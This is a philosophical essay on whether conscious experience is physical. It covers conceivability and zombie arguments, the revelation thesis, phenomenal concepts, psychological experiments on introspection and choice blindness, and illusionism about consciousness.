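The ancients could conceive of the Evening Star existing without the Morning Star only because they did not know the defeater, namely that both were Venus.

An obvious objection to the idea that I could exist without any body is that I *am* my body. Yablo replied that the evidence does not show this. My body and I have the same size, shape and weight, but so do a statue and the clay it is made of, and the clay would survive being squashed while the statue would not. To show that my body and I are one thing, rather than two things that coincide, someone would need evidence that we could survive the same changes. That evidence would have to come from what we can conceive, and conceivability seems to favour the dualist.

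Yablo also considered the worry that the thought "I" contains very little information about what it refers to, as Kant had argued. Suppose I mistake a trimmed shrub for my friend. I can conceive of "that individual" cheating at cards, but that doesn't show it is possible, because that individual is a shrub. He answered that I should doubt what I conceive about myself only if I have a specific reason to think I am making such a mistake. Otherwise I would also have to doubt that I could have existed without Margaret Truman, since the word "I" alone does not rule out that I am her.

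This is a good reply to someone who says only that I might be wrong. But I have a specific reason to suspect that I am a living animal, and none to suspect that I am Margaret Truman. Anaesthetics and brain injuries affect my thinking, and it is simpler to suppose that my chair holds one thinker than that it holds both a thinker and an animal that coincide. If I am an animal, I probably could not exist without any matter. So conceiving that I exist without matter gives a dualist some evidence, but other evidence may outweigh it.

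Even if Yablo is right, it follows only that I *could* exist without a body. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to go further in *Dualism Intact* (1996). He argued that it is conceivable that I, who am conscious now, continue to exist without my body, and that this could happen only if I already have a non-bodily part, which is the only part essential to me. He defended the argument against several critics, including Shoemaker.

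Swinburne's added step makes the starting point harder to accept. If I could survive the loss of my body only because I now have a soul, I need a reason to believe I have a soul before I can be confident that I could survive. Someone unsure whether she has a soul should be equally unsure whether her survival is really possible or only looks possible.

### A world without aches

David Chalmers's argument is about conscious states, so it supports property dualism even if the thinker is an animal. He had used a version of it in 1996. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, lets P stand for the complete truth about the world's fundamental physics and Q for some truth about consciousness, such as that a certain woman has a toothache. The simple version is:

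1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

In this literature, a *zombie* is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. The woman's zombie twin would hold her jaw, ring the dentist and say she was certain it hurt. If a world of zombies is possible, the physical facts do not determine the facts about consciousness, which is why most philosophers accept line 3.

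Chalmers strengthened "conceivable" to exclude mistakes about what we can conceive. I may seem to conceive of 1,001 being prime until I do the arithmetic. Something is *ideally* conceivable if no amount of reasoning alone could rule it out. This also deals with Arnauld's man who doubts Pythagoras's theorem, because a proof would show him that a right triangle that violates it is impossible. But the stronger standard makes line 1 harder to establish. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, but nobody can reason ideally, so there may still be one.

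Water raises a different difficulty. Reasoning alone cannot tell us that water is H₂O, so it is ideally conceivable that it is not, but if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers therefore distinguished two ways of judging a sentence by a possible world. In one possible world, the lakes and rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. If we learned that *our* world was like that, we would say that water is not H₂O. So "water is not H₂O" is true of some possible world taken as actual, and Chalmers calls it "1-possible". But given that our own lakes contain H₂O, the other world has no water, only something like it. The sentence is therefore not true of any world taken as an alternative to ours, and it is not "2-possible".

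The refined argument is:

1. It is ideally conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If so, it is 1-possible.
3. If it is 1-possible, it is 2-possible.
4. If it is 2-possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Line 3 fails for water because something can seem to be water without being water. Chalmers thinks line 3 is much more plausible for consciousness because, as Kripke argued, whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness. So if we imagine a world where nothing feels like an ache, we cannot redescribe it as a world where aches exist but don't feel like aches.

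Line 3 also requires that nothing could behave exactly as mass or charge does without being mass or charge. A physicalist can question this, because the zombie world might obey all our equations but contain "pseudo-mass" and "pseudo-charge", while the real mass and charge in our world might still guarantee that we are conscious. This reply allows for an unusual view, that physics describes how matter behaves and the hidden nature of matter accounts for consciousness. Some supporters of this view are panpsychists, who think that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter.

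Yablo had defended Descartes's use of conceiving, but he did not accept Chalmers's. *Concepts and consciousness* (Yablo 1999) discusses the conditional "if matters are physically like so, there is pain", which we seem able to understand and yet imagine false. Yablo distinguishes two senses of "understand". In one sense we do understand the conditional, but we don't need zombie worlds to explain how we can imagine it false. In the other we would need them, but we don't understand "there is pain" in that sense. Either way, he thinks, our being able to imagine zombies doesn't show that zombie worlds are possible.

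The woman's certainty about her ache supports Q, and so supports the claim that physicalists have an ache to account for. But it does not support any of the numbered premises. To accept those, she needs reasons to trust her imagination about physical worlds in general, which her certainty about the ache does not provide.

### What an ache shows about itself

The revelation argument doesn't need other possible worlds. It starts from the claim that in feeling an ache, a person learns what an ache essentially is. Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, sets out a group of claims that cannot all be true, and with the toothache as the example they give this argument:

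1. If the woman has an ache, she knows, or is in a position to know, what it essentially is.
2. She has an ache.
3. She is not in a position to know that it is a brain state.
4. Therefore, it is not essentially a brain state.

Line 3 means that attending to the ache, however carefully, would not show her that it was a brain state. The argument is valid, and line 1 is the premise about introspection that Polyander and his defenders lacked.

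Stoljar points out that the argument would refute many theories besides physicalism. Suppose someone holds that an ache is a thought in the mind of God. The woman cannot discover that by attending to her tooth, so by the same argument her ache is not a divine thought either. If line 1 is true, an ache has no nature beyond what she can find in it.

Stoljar also distinguishes revelation from *self-presentation*, the much weaker claim that having an experience puts me in a position to know *that* I am having it. I can know that there is a diamond in my pocket without knowing what diamonds essentially are, since I may know no chemistry. In the same way, the woman could know that she had an ache without knowing what aches essentially are. Conversely, a person could know what an itch essentially is without knowing that she had one, because being hers is not part of the essence of an itch.

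The cogito supplies knowledge of the weaker kind, knowledge *that* something is occurring. Descartes could not be wrong that he was thinking, and the woman may be unable to be mistaken that her tooth hurts. But even if this certainty is infallible, indubitable and incorrigible, we cannot infer from it *what* the thought or pain is unless we add revelation as a further premise.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought revelation was part of our ordinary understanding of experience, partly because so many philosophers found it obvious. As a materialist, he also thought it was false. In *Should a materialist believe in qualia?* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1995), he concluded that if materialism is true, nothing perfectly deserves the name "qualia", meaning the felt qualities of experiences, but some physical states probably deserve it imperfectly. He was content to call those states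 qualia, though he admitted that there was no settled answer to how closely a state must match to deserve the name.

Lewis thought a materialist had to give up very little, but Adams (1995) replied that it was "much too much". For Adams, what an experience is like for the person who has it completely determines the identity of its felt quality. Adams thinks that if a hidden physical nature determines which quality it is, the materialist is no longer talking about that quality.

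Stoljar doubts that ordinary people believe in revelation. Most people think that a fox can feel pain, and perhaps that it understands in some way what pain is while it is in pain. But it seems incredible that the fox is in a position to know pain's essence. A claim about essences also can't be obvious in the way that it is obvious that toothaches hurt. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), survey participants answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. This suggests that ordinary opinion is not firmly dualist, though someone could believe in revelation without having concluded anything about physicalism from it.

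Lewis suspected that Kripke had relied on revelation when he said that we pick out pain by "its immediate phenomenological quality". Stoljar disagrees. He takes Kripke to mean that the woman knows, of the property she is feeling, that *this* is pain. She can know that without knowing what the property essentially is, just as I may know of my neighbour Fred that he stole my bicycle, because I saw him do it, without knowing who he is. So Kripke's claim that whatever feels like pain is pain does not imply that feeling pain reveals its whole nature.

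If that is right, physicalists cannot answer Kripke and Chalmers just by denying revelation. Stoljar (2005), in *Lewis On Revelation*, supports this with an argument against behaviourism. We can conceive of a perfect actor who behaves exactly like someone in pain but feels nothing, and this is a good reason to think that pain is not just a way of behaving. The argument has the same form as the zombie argument. If such arguments depended on revelation, denying revelation would also mean giving up this one, which Stoljar thinks is a fine argument.

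### From certainty to essence

The British philosopher Philip Goff thinks revelation makes a better case against physicalism than the conceivability argument does. His version of revelation, as quoted in a review of his 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, is that "phenomenal concepts reveal the complete nature of the conscious states they refer to". For Goff, when the woman forms a concept of her ache by feeling it, she learns everything essential about the ache.

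Goff also uses certainty to argue for revelation. *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency* examines his claim that our judgements about our present experiences are "Super Justified", meaning that they are about as secure as simple mathematical judgements and more secure than ordinary judgements about what we see. He argues that revelation would explain this security. Someone who grasps what a triangle is can see that it must have three sides, because nothing about being a triangle is hidden from her. Similarly, if nothing about being an ache is hidden from the woman, it is easy to understand how she can be so sure that she has one.

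This is the closest modern relative of the argument from certainty. It succeeds only if revelation best explains the security, but there are other explanations. A follower of Shoemaker might say that the woman's belief that she is in pain contains the pain as a part. If so, the belief cannot be false, whatever pain is made of. Burge's account of thought also shows that security does not require revelation. I cannot be wrong that I am now thinking that water is wet, even if I don't know the chemistry that makes it a thought about water.

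Critics have also objected that revelation would make experiences too easy to tell apart. Suppose I look at three red patches and can distinguish the first from the third, but cannot distinguish either from the second. If I knew the complete nature of each colour experience, I should be able to tell whenever two of them differed. But my experience of the second patch must differ from at least one of the other two, since those differ from each other. A defender could reply that a patch looks different depending on what I compare it to, so I have more than three experiences.

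Miranda-Quiroga (2025) argues that revelation does not give access to all the essential facts about experiences. It leaves out what they depend on, how they relate to one another and what they are disposed to cause. Goff (2020), in *Revelation, consciousness+ and the phenomenal powers view*, recognises a related problem about causes. Introspection does not seem to show that experiences are essentially causal, so revelation pushes its defenders towards epiphenomenalism. That view has the awkward result that pain never causes anyone to ring the dentist, although people assume it does.

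A defender can retreat to partial revelation. Feeling an ache plausibly teaches the woman *something* essential about it, such as that it is unpleasant. But if she learns only part of its nature, the rest may be physical. Cortesi, in *The Thesis of Revelation in the Philosophy of Mind*, reports wide agreement that most versions of revelation conflict with almost any coherent form of physicalism, while at least the moderate versions can seem plausible. The versions that leave part of an experience's nature hidden are easier to believe, but they support line 4 only with another premise that rules out the hidden part being physical.

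Some philosophers describe the woman's relation to her ache as *acquaintance*, a term they take from Russell. Katalin Balog's *Phenomenal Concepts* describes acquaintance as a special way of knowing one's own mind that is direct and incorrigible. On some accounts, it also shows what an experience essentially is. A dualist needs that last claim. A physicalist can accept that the woman is acquainted with her ache, in the sense that she is directly aware of it, but deny that she therefore knows its whole nature.

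### Two concepts of one ache

Many physicalists now agree that zombies are conceivable. According to Papineau, they concede this to Kripke but argue that dualism does not follow, because the conceivability of zombies comes from the peculiar way we think about experiences. Brian Loar gave the most influential version of this reply in 1990.

Loar held that a phenomenal concept refers to a physical property directly, not through some accidental feature of it. This respects Kripke's point that we pick out heat by its effects but do not pick out pain that way. It also avoids the extra non-physical property that worried Smart, because the property the woman is thinking of is the ache itself, and she needs no second property to recognise it by.

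She can also think of the same property in a neurologist's terms. The two concepts play very different roles in her mind. She can learn the neurologist's concept from a textbook without having had a toothache, but she uses the phenomenal concept by having an ache or recalling one. She cannot reason from one concept to the other, so she can always conceive of the brain state without the ache. On this account, she would find zombies conceivable even if they were impossible.

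Someone who knows a tune only by humming it may be surprised to learn that it is the one printed in front of her, but she does not conclude that there are two tunes. The comparison has limits, because a trained musician can hear an unfamiliar tune in her head by reading the score, while nobody has learned to work out from a brain scan how an unfamiliar pain would feel.

Polcyn (2007), in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, argues that Loar's position is inconsistent. Polcyn thinks that if each concept refers directly, each presents the property as it essentially is, and that two independent concepts that both do this cannot refer to the same property. Loar's defender should deny that referring directly to a property means presenting its essence. I can refer to a stone by pointing at it without knowing what it is made of.

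But pointing is a poor model for feeling. If the woman's phenomenal concept gave her no more information about her ache than pointing gives me about the stone, she could know that she had *this* without knowing whether it was more like an itch or a smell. She plainly knows more than that. So a physicalist has to say that she learns something of what an ache is like by feeling it, without learning that it is physical. This position lies between revelation and mere pointing, and it is hard to state exactly.

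Chalmers raised a more general difficulty. Suppose the physicalist explains our situation by some feature C of our minds, such as having phenomenal concepts of Loar's kind. Chalmers asked whether we can conceive of creatures who are physically like us but lack C.

- If we can, then C is as hard to explain physically as consciousness was, and the physicalist has only moved the gap.
- If we cannot, then zombies have C too. But a zombie is not in our situation, because she does not know what it is like to have a toothache and is wrong when she says that she has one. So C does not explain what is special about our situation.

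A physicalist can accept the first option. On her view, a phenomenal concept may have an ache, or the memory of one, as a part. We can conceive of the physical facts without the ache, so we can also conceive of them without the concept. She will say that both scenarios are impossible, and for the same reason. Chalmers can fairly complain that she is using the account of phenomenal concepts to defend itself. But she needs only to show that creatures like us would still find zombies conceivable if physicalism were true, not that physicalism is true, and she is entitled to assume physicalism for that purpose.

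### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They had invited 7,685, so a little under a quarter took part. According to Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 per cent towards non-physicalism. The other 15.9 per cent were undecided, preferred another view or found the question too unclear to answer. About three quarters of the non-physicalists were dualists, and the rest were panpsychists.

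SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that, on a separate question about consciousness, 33 per cent favoured functionalism, 22 per cent dualism and 13 per cent the identity theory. Under 8 per cent favoured panpsychism, and under 5 per cent favoured eliminativism, the view that consciousness does not exist. Dualism and Putnam's functionalism were therefore both more popular than the identity theory of Place and Smart, which was Kripke's main target.

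## How certain self-knowledge is: experiments and illusionism since 1977

Kripke, Chalmers and Goff all start their arguments from an ache the woman knows she has. Since 1977, psychologists have tested how well people know their own minds and have often found that they do badly. Some philosophers also argue that her ache lacks the special felt quality she seems most certain of.

### Stockings and a job applicant

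In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known study, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports that the pairs attracted, from left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

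Most of these people may have been right that position didn't affect their choice. If it had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen each pair, or about 26 for the two pairs on the right. About 37 chose those two, so position need only have swayed about 11 people. But anyone who thought her pair had a finer weave was wrong, because the pairs were identical.

Later researchers have had mixed results with the position effect, and one team found it only when passers-by were under time pressure. In *Preferring the One in the Middle* (2011), people choosing from a vertical line of five identical pairs of socks preferred those in the middle.

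Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that compared self-knowledge with knowledge of others. Women read a long application from a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

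For intelligence, the readers' reports of what had influenced their judgements correlated at 0.94 with the actual influences, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the other three judgements the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so those reports were inaccurate. The outsiders did about as well as the readers on all four, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence, and their guesses closely matched the readers' reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theories about what influences people.

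This is good evidence for Ryle's claim that we know ourselves much as we know others, at least when it comes to the causes of our judgements. It is not conclusive, because each correlation compares group averages for only five details. The averages would not reveal a reader who knew better than any outsider what had influenced *her*.

The British philosopher Peter Carruthers has developed a modern version of Ryle's claim. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that we learn of our own beliefs, desires and decisions with the same ability we use to interpret other people. National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) explains that, on this theory, the only difference is that we have some extra evidence about ourselves, such as inner speech and mental images. But Carruthers still allows that people can introspect what they perceive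 and imagine, so his theory leaves the woman's knowledge of her ache largely intact.

Nisbett and Wilson made a similar exception. They wrote that a person knows "what his current sensations are" and can know such facts with near certainty. A person may know that she prefers the stockings on the right without knowing why. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

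One experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's review concerns pain. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it, giving some a good reason and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, but they did not report significantly less pain. The proposed explanation was that they had justified their decision to themselves by deciding that the shocks did not hurt much. If so, their pain changed and their reports did not reflect it. But their pain may have stayed the same while their bodies reacted less, in which case their reports were accurate.

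### Defending a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson inferred most of these mistakes from differences between groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported a way to detect such mistakes in individuals. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had not chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

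In 354 switched trials, people noticed the switch at once only 13 per cent of the time. Including everyone who later said they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so they could not have been describing their original reasons. Others described the face they had chosen, although they were holding the other one. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

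*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment with 30 people. For some choices, the interviewer kept the photograph face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the person relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what they had looked at and what happened next, but never why they had made the choice. People detected 20 of 25 switches after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 without them.

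The difference is large, but the interviewer knew which photographs had been switched and might have given unintended hints. Petitmengin and colleagues defended this arrangement by noting that it matched the original experiment and that they had checked the transcripts. A more important limitation is that detecting a switch requires only remembering the face. A person could remember which face she chose and still be wrong about what attracted her to it.

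People may also notice a switch and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested it again in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), with choices made on a computer. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer switched eight of each person's choices. People reported 56 per cent of the switches. But when the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs again, they correctly identified 84 per cent, including 115 of the 138 they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at switched pictures, whether or not they reported the switch, as pupils do when people are surprised.

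Some participants said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Most of those who never spoke up thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of these ten said they had made up reasons for choosing them. They could invent reasons for a choice they knew was not theirs.

A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave less clear results. After learning of the trick, they could identify only 20 of the 68 switches they had not mentioned. So people may have failed to notice many of the switches in 2005, when the pictures were also faces and a sleight of hand made the switch harder to suspect. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which suggests that they otherwise trust the experimenter over their own memory.

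The people in these experiments had to remember or explain a choice they had made seconds earlier. None of the experiments tests whether people know what they are feeling now. The woman with the toothache does not need to remember her ache or identify its cause to know that she has it.

### At the edge of the visual field

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people are also bad at describing their current experience. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he asks readers to look at a desk and say how much of it they see clearly at any one moment. Most people think they see a fairly large area in sharp detail, perhaps a square foot.

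An experiment that Schwitzgebel takes from Dennett suggests otherwise. A person stares straight ahead, holds a playing card they have not looked at out to one side at arm's length, and slowly moves it towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks out fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

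The card test directly measures only what people can *detect*, and their experience might still be sharp at the edges if the brain filled in the missing detail. Schwitzgebel's main evidence is that most people he has talked to change their minds once they practise attending to things they are not looking at. He suspects they were wrong at first because they looked at the stapler or the pen whenever they wondered whether it was clear. Even if they were right before and are wrong now, they have at some point made a large mistake about what they were experiencing at the time.

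A natural reply is that these people misdescribe an experience they certainly have. In the comments on the online essay *I lost my faith in introspection and you can too*, one reader argues that the card experiment casts doubt on our beliefs about how much colour we experience at the edges of vision, but not on the existence of the experience. *Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment* (2016) adds that mistakes about experience come from the same sources as mistakes about the things we perceive. If that is right, introspection has no special defect and no special protection against error.

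The reply does not cover all of Schwitzgebel's examples, because some disputes are about whether a kind of experience occurs at all. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has a distinctive feel, beyond any images, inner speech or emotions that come with it. Seventeen concluded that it did and eight that it did not. Unless the two groups have very different minds, one of them was wrong about its own experience.

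People also disagree about whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes. The question is hard to settle because asking it may create the feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Introspection* compares this to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she looks. *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* describes a study that sampled people's experience at particular moments. Most participants who were asked about vision reported some visual experience in every sample, but people reported feelings of touch less often. The author is uncertain how to interpret these results.

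Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about the redness of a bright object in front of you. But he thinks optimists about introspection choose these examples because they are easy. People confuse mild pains with itches, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt.

Schwitzgebel also argues that if you might be dreaming, you might be wrong about which colours you are experiencing. In dreams we make absurd judgements, as when he took a seal to be his sister and saw nothing odd about it. A dreamer might likewise judge that she is seeing red without having any experience of red. Schwitzgebel's example is about colour, but if the same is possible for pain, the woman could dream that her tooth ached and feel nothing. The possibility of dreaming would then cast doubt on her ache as well as her tooth. She may protest that she plainly has more than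 a judgement now, but she might make the same protest in the dream.

Schwitzgebel accepts that some thoughts, such as "I am thinking", cannot be false. He regards this kind of infallibility as easy to achieve, since a person who signals "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore cannot be wrong either. The signaller does not need to look inward to get this right, and Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of the thinker.

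### Dennett on seeming

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher, wrote his doctoral thesis at Oxford under Ryle. He went further than Schwitzgebel and argued that qualia do not exist. He used the word to mean felt qualities that are private, impossible to put into words, independent of everything else about a person, and directly known to whoever has them.

In his 1988 paper *Quining Qualia*, Dennett imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the coffee they are paid to keep the same. Chase says the coffee tastes as it always did, but he has become more demanding. Sanborn says his palate has changed, so the coffee no longer tastes the same. Either could be wrong. The taste might have changed slowly for Chase while his memory of it changed too, and he could not discover this by taking another sip and concentrating.

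Dennett concluded that if people can be wrong about whether their qualia have changed, they know those qualia less intimately than philosophers suppose. Chase could reply that he is certain only of how the coffee tastes now. He would then be certain of very little, since he could no longer say whether this taste is the one he used to like. The woman with the toothache is in a better position, because she can know that her tooth hurts now even though she may not know whether it hurts more than it did yesterday.

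In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett discussed a pattern of lines that makes most people see a faint pink ring where the page is white. He denied that there is any pink in the mind either. People judge that there is a pink ring, and he thought that its seeming pink to them was nothing more than this judgement. He wrote, "There is no such phenomenon as really seeming". Place had said much the same about the green after-image, but he thought that the person who reports one is having an experience. Dennett replaced the experience with a judgement, or a collection of judgements and reactions.

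Dennett's claim is hard to accept for familiar illusions. If I have measured two lines and know they are equal, one may still look longer, although I no longer judge that it is. So its looking longer can't be my judgement that it is longer. Dennett could reply that I am still inclined to make that judgement and merely resist it. But I may feel no such inclination about an illusion I have known since childhood, and the line still looks longer.

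### Illusionism and the retort to it

The British philosopher Keith Frankish named this kind of view *illusionism* and developed it more carefully in his 2016 paper *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. He holds that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties, such as the awfulness of an ache considered purely as a feeling. When the woman attends to her ache, her brain tracks a real, complicated physical state that makes her wince and want the ache to stop, but represents that state to her as a simple, private quality. Frankish calls the physical property that her brain misrepresents *quasi-phenomenal*.

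Armstrong had allowed that the woman might be mistaken about being in pain on a particular occasion. Frankish thinks everyone is always mistaken about what pains are like, but he does not deny that people have toothaches, that toothaches are bad, or that dentists should treat them.

Many philosophers think this view refutes itself. If I seem to see water in a desert, there may be no water, but I am having an experience as of water. Similarly, if I seem to be in pain, I am having a painful experience. The American philosopher John Searle made this objection to Dennett in 1995 and invited readers to pinch their forearms. He held that, for consciousness, there is no difference between how things seem and how they are.

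The objection can be set out like this:

1. It seems to the woman that her ache has a special felt quality.
2. If something seems to her to have a felt quality, she has an experience with a felt quality.
3. Therefore, she has an experience with a felt quality.

Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. Schwitzgebel, who is not an illusionist, draws the same distinction. If I say "it seems to me that the Democrats will lose", I am giving an opinion, not describing an experience. If I say that one of two lines seems longer although I know they are equal, I am describing how they look to me.

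If "seems" in line 1 describes a feeling, the illusionist rejects line 1 because the line assumes what is in dispute. If the word means only that the woman's brain represents her ache as having a special quality, the illusionist accepts line 1 and rejects line 2. Representing something, even falsely, does not by itself require an experience. A car's navigation system, for example, can show the car driving through a lake without having any experience of water.

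This reply also handles the two lines better than Dennett's did. My visual system can keep representing one line as longer after I stop believing it is longer, just as the navigation system may keep showing the lake.

The reply shows that illusionism does not contradict itself, but it does not make illusionism believable. A navigation system that represented itself as being in agony would not be suffering, but the woman is. Chalmers argues that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody does if illusionism is true, and that illusionism is therefore false. Frankish can answer that people do feel pain, in the sense that they have states that alarm them and that they desperately want to end. His opponents think this leaves out that people want these states to end because the states hurt.

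Each side accuses the other of assuming what it needs to prove. The woman says she knows how her ache feels because she is directly aware of it. Frankish replies that she has to represent the ache to think or talk about it, and that a representation can be false. She can answer that the ache hurt before she thought anything about it. But to offer this as evidence, she has to rely on a judgement about the ache, and Frankish doubts that judgement.

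Part of the disagreement is about what the woman is supposed to be certain of. If "felt quality" means something that no physical state could have, it is easy to doubt that she knows she has one just by attending to her tooth. According to Closer To Truth, Schwitzgebel thinks views denying consciousness are plausible only because they define it in an inflated way. He prefers to define it by example, as whatever pains, vivid images and the way red things look obviously have in common. The woman can be much more certain that she has a conscious state in this sense. But an illusionist could accept that, because the definition does not say what the examples have in common.

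### Why people think consciousness is a problem

The *hard problem* of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why physical processes produce experience. In his 2018 paper *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, he took up what he called the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem and say that no account of the brain could capture how an ache feels. Saying such things is behaviour, so a physical account of the brain should in principle be able to explain it, whether or not it can explain experience.

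Putnam's machine is a simple example of how such an explanation might work. It can report being in state A without checking its switches, so it could conclude that state A is not a state of its switches. Perhaps human brains also track their own states in a simplified way that leaves out the neurons, and people therefore take these states to be simple and non-physical.

An illusionist can turn a successful explanation into an argument:

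1. Physical processes completely explain why people believe that they have special phenomenal properties.
2. The explanation does not require anyone to have such properties.
3. If so, it would be a coincidence if the belief were true.
4. Therefore, the belief is not justified.

Suppose I learn that a hypnotist made me believe there is a fox in my garden, and would have done so whether or not there was one. There may be a fox, but I should stop relying on my belief. According to the argument, we should treat our beliefs about phenomenal properties the same way.

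Chalmers takes the argument seriously but rejects illusionism. He thinks consciousness may be involved in producing our beliefs about it, in which case line 2 is false. A physicalist who identifies aches with brain states can say this easily, because on her view an explanation that mentions the right brain state already mentions the ache. This is much harder for a dualist who thinks aches have no physical effects. She has to say that the woman's belief is justified by her direct awareness of the ache, even though the ache plays no part in making her say she has one.

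The same difficulty arises in the zombie argument, where the woman's zombie twin would also say that she was certain. The woman's saying so is therefore no evidence that she has an ache. A dualist will answer that the woman has evidence her twin lacks, the ache itself. The illusionist will point out that the twin would give the same answer and be wrong.

Frankish responded to Chalmers by arguing that the meta-problem *is* the problem of consciousness. On his view, once we have explained why people believe in phenomenal properties, there is nothing left to explain. But illusionists do not yet have that explanation. François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has pointed out that the illusion of phenomenal properties is unusually strong. People can easily believe that two lines are equal when one looks longer, but most find it hard even to make sense of the idea that they seem to be in pain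 but nothing really feels like anything. Illusionists need to explain why it seems impossible to be wrong about this when we can accept being wrong in other illusions.

### How much certainty is left

A realist about experience can accept almost all the experimental results. The woman may be wrong about why she chose her dentist, whether her ache is worse than it was this morning, and how much of the waiting room she can see clearly. She may even be unsure whether a faint sensation in her gum is a pain or a tingle. The realist insists only that, when her tooth hurts badly, she cannot reasonably doubt that she is having an experience and that it is unpleasant.

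According to illusionists, a person with an ache can still be certain that she is thinking, since doubting it is a way of thinking. She may also be very confident that something is wrong in her that she badly wants to stop. But she cannot be certain that her ache has a felt quality beyond the physical state that her brain is representing.

I find the realist's position more plausible, because every premise of the argument for illusionism is less obvious to me than that a bad toothache hurts. But this only supports the claim that the toothache hurts. To conclude that the pain is non-physical, we would also need revelation, the thesis that having an experience shows us its whole nature. That is hard to believe if people can argue for a week about whether thinking feels like anything.
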